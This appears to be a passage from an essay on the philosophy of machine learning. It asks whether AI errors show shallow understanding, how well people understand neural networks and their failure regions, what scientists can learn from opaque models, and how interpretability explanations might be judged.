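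The finding also comes from older models that read a whole number such as 226 as one token. Nikankin and colleagues note that a model that reads one digit at a time might work differently. Current models can write out their working or run a program, in which case they no longer depend on such rules for the whole sum.

### Illusions, theorems and unfamiliar patterns

People also make strange errors about things they understand. In a well-known illusion, a line with outward-pointing arrowheads looks shorter than an equally long line with inward-pointing ones. Someone who knows the lines are equal still sees a difference, but we don't conclude that they don't understand length. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* showed that pictures altered to fool neural networks can also mislead people who see them only briefly.

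Some language model errors are of this type. DeepSeek-V3, for instance, miscounted the Ds in DEEPSEEK because of how the word is split into tokens, so the error was poor evidence about the model's grasp of counting. The comparison with people is limited, though, because most people see the same illusions and psychologists have catalogued them, so we know when to measure rather than trust our eyes. Nobody has a comparable catalogue for a new language model.

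Success on difficult tasks is a second reason to doubt that models understand only shallowly. AI systems have now proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove, so they can't have copied the proofs from their training data. Computers have checked many of these proofs. There are far too many possible proofs for a blind search to find a long one, so a system that succeeds must have some sense of which steps are likely to lead to a proof, at least in that area of mathematics. This is true even if, as a defender of the Potemkin argument could reply, a proof is just another test designed for people, and a system that makes many attempts needs only one to pass the checker.

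However, models still make odd errors. GPT-5.2, for example, got some of Hu and colleagues' everyday questions wrong. So a model's best work is a poor guide to how badly it can fail. These errors are stronger evidence against broad and reliable understanding than against deep understanding of particular subjects.

A third reply is that some apparent errors may not be errors. Ilyas and colleagues found that the faint patterns behind many adversarial examples also help to classify ordinary pictures, so Buckner argues that we should be slow to dismiss these patterns as noise. Many birds have four types of colour receptor, while most people have three, so a bird can see real contrasts in plumage that looks uniform to us. Similarly, a network might detect real patterns in proteins or particle collisions that no person could recognise.

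Buckner's argument draws on a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald anyone has examined is green. It is also "grue", a word Goodman defined to mean green before a certain future date and blue after it. The evidence fits both descriptions equally well, yet we expect the next emerald to be green. Goodman thought we prefer "green" only because we are used to it. Others, such as W. V. Quine, replied that evolution has given us a sense of which similarities are worth following. A network has no evolutionary history, so it may rely on properties that predict well but seem as unnatural to us as grue.

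Besides real patterns and noise, Buckner describes artefacts, which are patterns that arise from the way an instrument interacts with the world. For example, the pitch of a train's horn seems to drop as the train passes, although the horn doesn't change. A naive listener will think the horn changed, but someone who knows the cause can use the drop to work out the train's speed. If a network's faint patterns are artefacts, we need to know where they come from to decide whether to rely on them. Some evidence supports this view, since Li, Wang and colleagues found that the patterns were much less useful to networks trained by other methods.

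"Gibbon" is still the wrong answer for the altered panda, because the task was to name the animal in the photograph, which is a panda. But Buckner's argument makes the error weaker evidence that the network has learned nothing real about pandas or gibbons.

### From unforeseen errors to our own ignorance

Queloz and Beckmann point out that someone who understands a subject can still be wrong about it. Such errors follow a pattern because they come from the limits of the person's assumptions, whereas someone without understanding fails erratically. If so, we can judge a network's understanding only if we can tell patterned errors from erratic ones, which is harder the less we know about how the network works. For example, Claude's miscounting of line lengths near the string `@@` would have looked erratic to anyone who didn't know about its counting heads.

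The argument that we don't understand large networks goes as follows:

1. Whoever understands a system well can say where it will fail.
2. Nobody can say where large neural networks will fail.
3. So nobody understands large neural networks well.

The conclusion follows if "say where it will fail" means the same in both premises. If the phrase covers regions of failure, the second premise is too strong, because forecasters can predict, for example, that a base model will often get the birthdays of obscure people wrong. The second premise is close to true if it means that nobody can list a network's individual errors in advance. But then the first premise must also hold for individual errors, and whether it does depends on what understanding is.

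**Understanding as prediction.** Some philosophers, including Henk de Regt, associate understanding with the ability to make reliable predictions. On this view the first premise is true almost by definition, at least for predictions of the relevant kind. But understanding requires more than prediction. Someone who runs a probe on a network's activations can predict many of its errors without knowing what causes any of them. A person with a copy of the network and a complete answer key could find every error on a set of questions and still not know why they occur. So even if better probes made the second premise false, we would not necessarily understand the networks any better.

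Understanding something can mean knowing how its parts affect one another. A mechanic who understands an engine in this way knows that a faulty thermostat can stop the coolant from circulating and so make the engine overheat. This kind of understanding lets someone say what would happen if a part were different, which often reveals a failure region. For example, ARC's analysis of a network with 10 weights showed that the network fails when its two inputs are almost equal.

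However, knowing the causes doesn't always make individual cases predictable. A physicist understands how dice fall but can't predict the next throw. Nikankin and colleagues met the same problem with arithmetic when they compared 50 sums that Llama 3 8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. The wrong ones matched more of the model's rules on average, although the researchers had expected them to match fewer. The rules did give the correct answer slightly less total support in the sums that went wrong. So the mechanism that accounted for most of the model's success barely separated its errors from its correct answers.

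An error also depends on facts outside the network, so someone could understand every step a network takes to produce a sentence and still not know whether the sentence is true.

**Understanding as compression.** The mathematician Gregory Chaitin wrote that "comprehension is compression", and the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld has defended a similar view. When Johannes Kepler reduced two decades of planetary observations to three laws, he made the record much shorter and also made the planets easier to understand. If L(M) is the length in bits of a model M, and L(D | M) is the length of the data D once we know the model, then the model compresses the data when

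L(M) + L(D | M) < L(D)

We can apply this to a network's record of right and wrong answers. Suppose that it answers 10,000 questions and gets 100 wrong. Listing the results with one bit each takes 10,000 bits. If we know only the error rate p, an efficient code needs an average of

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

bits for each answer. With p = 1%, this comes to 0.081 bits per answer, or about 808 bits in all. Knowing that the network is nearly always right has therefore removed 92% of the record's length, although it doesn't locate a single error.

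Suppose a failure region contains 200 of the questions and 80 of the errors. If we use separate error rates inside and outside the region, the record takes about 402 bits. Describing the region in 50 letters and spaces takes at most about 240 more bits, so the total is roughly 640, which is still less than 808. A 100-character description would use more bits than it saved, although it could save bits overall with more questions.

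By this measure, someone can understand a network's overall record well while barely understanding its errors, so the first premise is false. Researchers are in much the same position when their circuits reproduce nearly all of GPT-2's right answers but few of its wrong ones. The premise is more plausible if we measure compression on the errors alone.

Queloz and Beckmann distinguish understanding from compression. Kepler shortened the planetary records by finding regularities in the planets' motion. A stenographer could also shorten them, using abbreviations that exploit regularities in the notation, but would learn nothing about the planets. Descriptions of failure regions can differ in the same way, since one that relies on a test's wording may be useless on the next test.

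The first premise is therefore false for individual errors, even in systems we understand as well as we understand dice. The premise is more plausible for failure regions, at least when many errors share a cause. A system may also be irreducible, in which case even someone who knows all its rules can't find its failures faster than by running it. The argument supports a narrower conclusion, that we poorly understand the causes of most large networks' errors.

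### Learning about the world from an opaque model

Scientists use networks they don't understand to study diseases, proteins and the climate. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, the philosopher Sullivan argues that scientists can learn how the world works this way. In Sullivan's view, the usual limit on what they can learn is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing it represents.

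Sullivan's first example is a simple model of segregation by the economist Thomas Schelling. Two kinds of coin lie on a board, and a coin moves to another square if fewer than 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind. After enough moves, the board is segregated. We can learn from this without knowing how a programmer implemented the rule or which route a particular coin took. The model shows that mild preferences could produce segregation. To conclude that they do produce it in real cities, we need evidence about why people move house, which we can't get by studying the program more closely.

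Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque:

- **Skin cancer.** A network classifies photographs of moles. Doctors already know that a mole's appearance is connected with cancer, so the link is strong, although the network learned mostly from white skin.
- **Medical records.** The Deep Patient model predicts many diseases from patients' records. It did surprisingly badly on diabetes without complications, probably because doctors test for it in routine check-ups. This suggests that the model partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests, so the link is weaker.
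- **Faces.** A network separated gay from straight people in dating-site photographs with an AUROC of 0.91 for men and 0.83 for women, using five pictures of each person. Its developers took this as support for a theory about hormones before birth. But the network also used grooming and conventions for profile pictures, which have nothing to do with such hormones.

Sullivan argues that since the three networks are about equally opaque, something else must explain why we can learn more from the first than from the last.

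The philosophers Räz and Beisbart reply that this defends only a weak kind of understanding. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) explains that the dispute depends on the difference between showing how something could happen and showing how it actually does. A network can suggest possible causes and point researchers towards useful experiments. But Räz and Beisbart argue that to explain what actually happens, researchers need to know why the network predicts well, because otherwise its success may come from a coincidence in the data.

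They also doubt the comparison with Schelling's model, whose rule fits in one sentence. Nobody can state a trained network's rule nearly as briefly. We also can't learn the rule by trying every input, because there are about 10^236 possible black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels.

The diabetes case seems to favour Räz and Beisbart. The reason for doubting Deep Patient's link to the disease is the suspicion that the model relies on doctors' decisions, which is a claim about how it works. In this case, at least, reducing link uncertainty meant learning more about the model. Still, Sullivan is right that knowledge of the model isn't enough, and Oh and Jin give a general reason. Scientists check a model's reliability by comparing its predictions with what happens, and they check an explanation's faithfulness by comparing it with the model. Neither check shows whether the model reaches its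 answer the way nature produces the outcome. Even a perfectly faithful explanation of a perfectly reliable model would leave this open, so any claim about real causes needs other evidence, such as an experiment.

A user who only needs correct answers may not have to predict a network's errors or understand their causes, provided the errors can be caught. A system that often produces faulty proofs can still be a reliable source of theorems if a computer checks each proof and discards the bad ones. Similarly, a biopsy can catch a network's false alarms about moles, though not the cancers the network misses. In such cases, the reliability comes from the whole procedure. This approach works only where checking is practical, which it seldom is for a biography or a long-range forecast.

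### What would count as understanding a network

If better explanations of networks are to help predict failures, researchers need a way to recognise them. Lee and colleagues propose three standards. An explanation should be falsifiable, so that a specific test could prove it wrong. It should be reproducible, so that researchers find the same mechanism again in other runs and on other data. And it should be predictive, so that it tells us what will happen under conditions that nobody has tried. They grade four families of methods:

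| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention patterns | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

A concept bottleneck model must identify concepts chosen by experts, such as signs of arthritis in a knee X-ray, and base its decision on them. The explanation is easy to test because an expert can correct a wrong concept and see whether the decision improves. Sparse autoencoders get a low grade because their features depend heavily on the data. In one case, researchers found a feature in chat conversations for refusing requests, but it did not carry over to ordinary web text.

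The standards build on one another. In the example of the neuron that might represent "doctor" or "male", both readings are reproducible on familiar data, and we can choose between them only by testing what each predicts about new data.

The grades are judgments, and Lee and colleagues describe no scoring procedure for them. The grade for attention looks too harsh, because attention patterns helped predict which bracket networks would follow the nesting rule. Grading a whole family of methods may also be a mistake, since one probe can transfer well and another badly. Applying the standards to individual claims about particular networks would be more informative.

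Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, are more hopeful, although they call present understanding primitive. They point out that researchers can record every weight and activation in a network and repeat an experiment as often as they like, which few other sciences allow. They see complexity as the obstacle, but physicists have often found simple laws in complex systems.

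They see the beginnings of such laws in several places. As networks grow, their average error on new data falls along smooth, predictable curves. Developers can choose a learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, on a small network and use almost the same rate on a much larger one if they scale the other settings correctly. Image generators with different designs can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise, which suggests that they have learned much the same thing.

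Simon and colleagues argue that the most successful networks are recent and that theorists now have far more to measure, in response to the objection that decades of work have produced no theory. They also argue that current theory is already useful for parts of large networks, as the learning-rate result shows, despite the objection that it covers only very simple ones. They compare their project to physics and the study of circuits to biology, and expect the two to help each other.

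Simon and colleagues, like Lee and colleagues, want explanations that make testable predictions, but the predictions are about different things. Simon and colleagues expect a theory that would mainly describe averages over a network or a whole dataset, and they prefer accurate average-case predictions to worst-case guarantees. A physicist can calculate the pressure of a gas without knowing where any molecule will go. Such a theory could likewise predict that a new model will make 2% fewer errors than the last one without predicting which errors will remain.

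It could still help a forecaster indirectly. Simon and colleagues list as an open question in what sense networks with different training learn similar internal representations. If they do, and if their errors come from what they share, a failure region found in one network should often exist in the next, and researchers could check for it before anyone uses the new network. But this may not hold, since a different random start was enough to change which strings the bracket networks got wrong.
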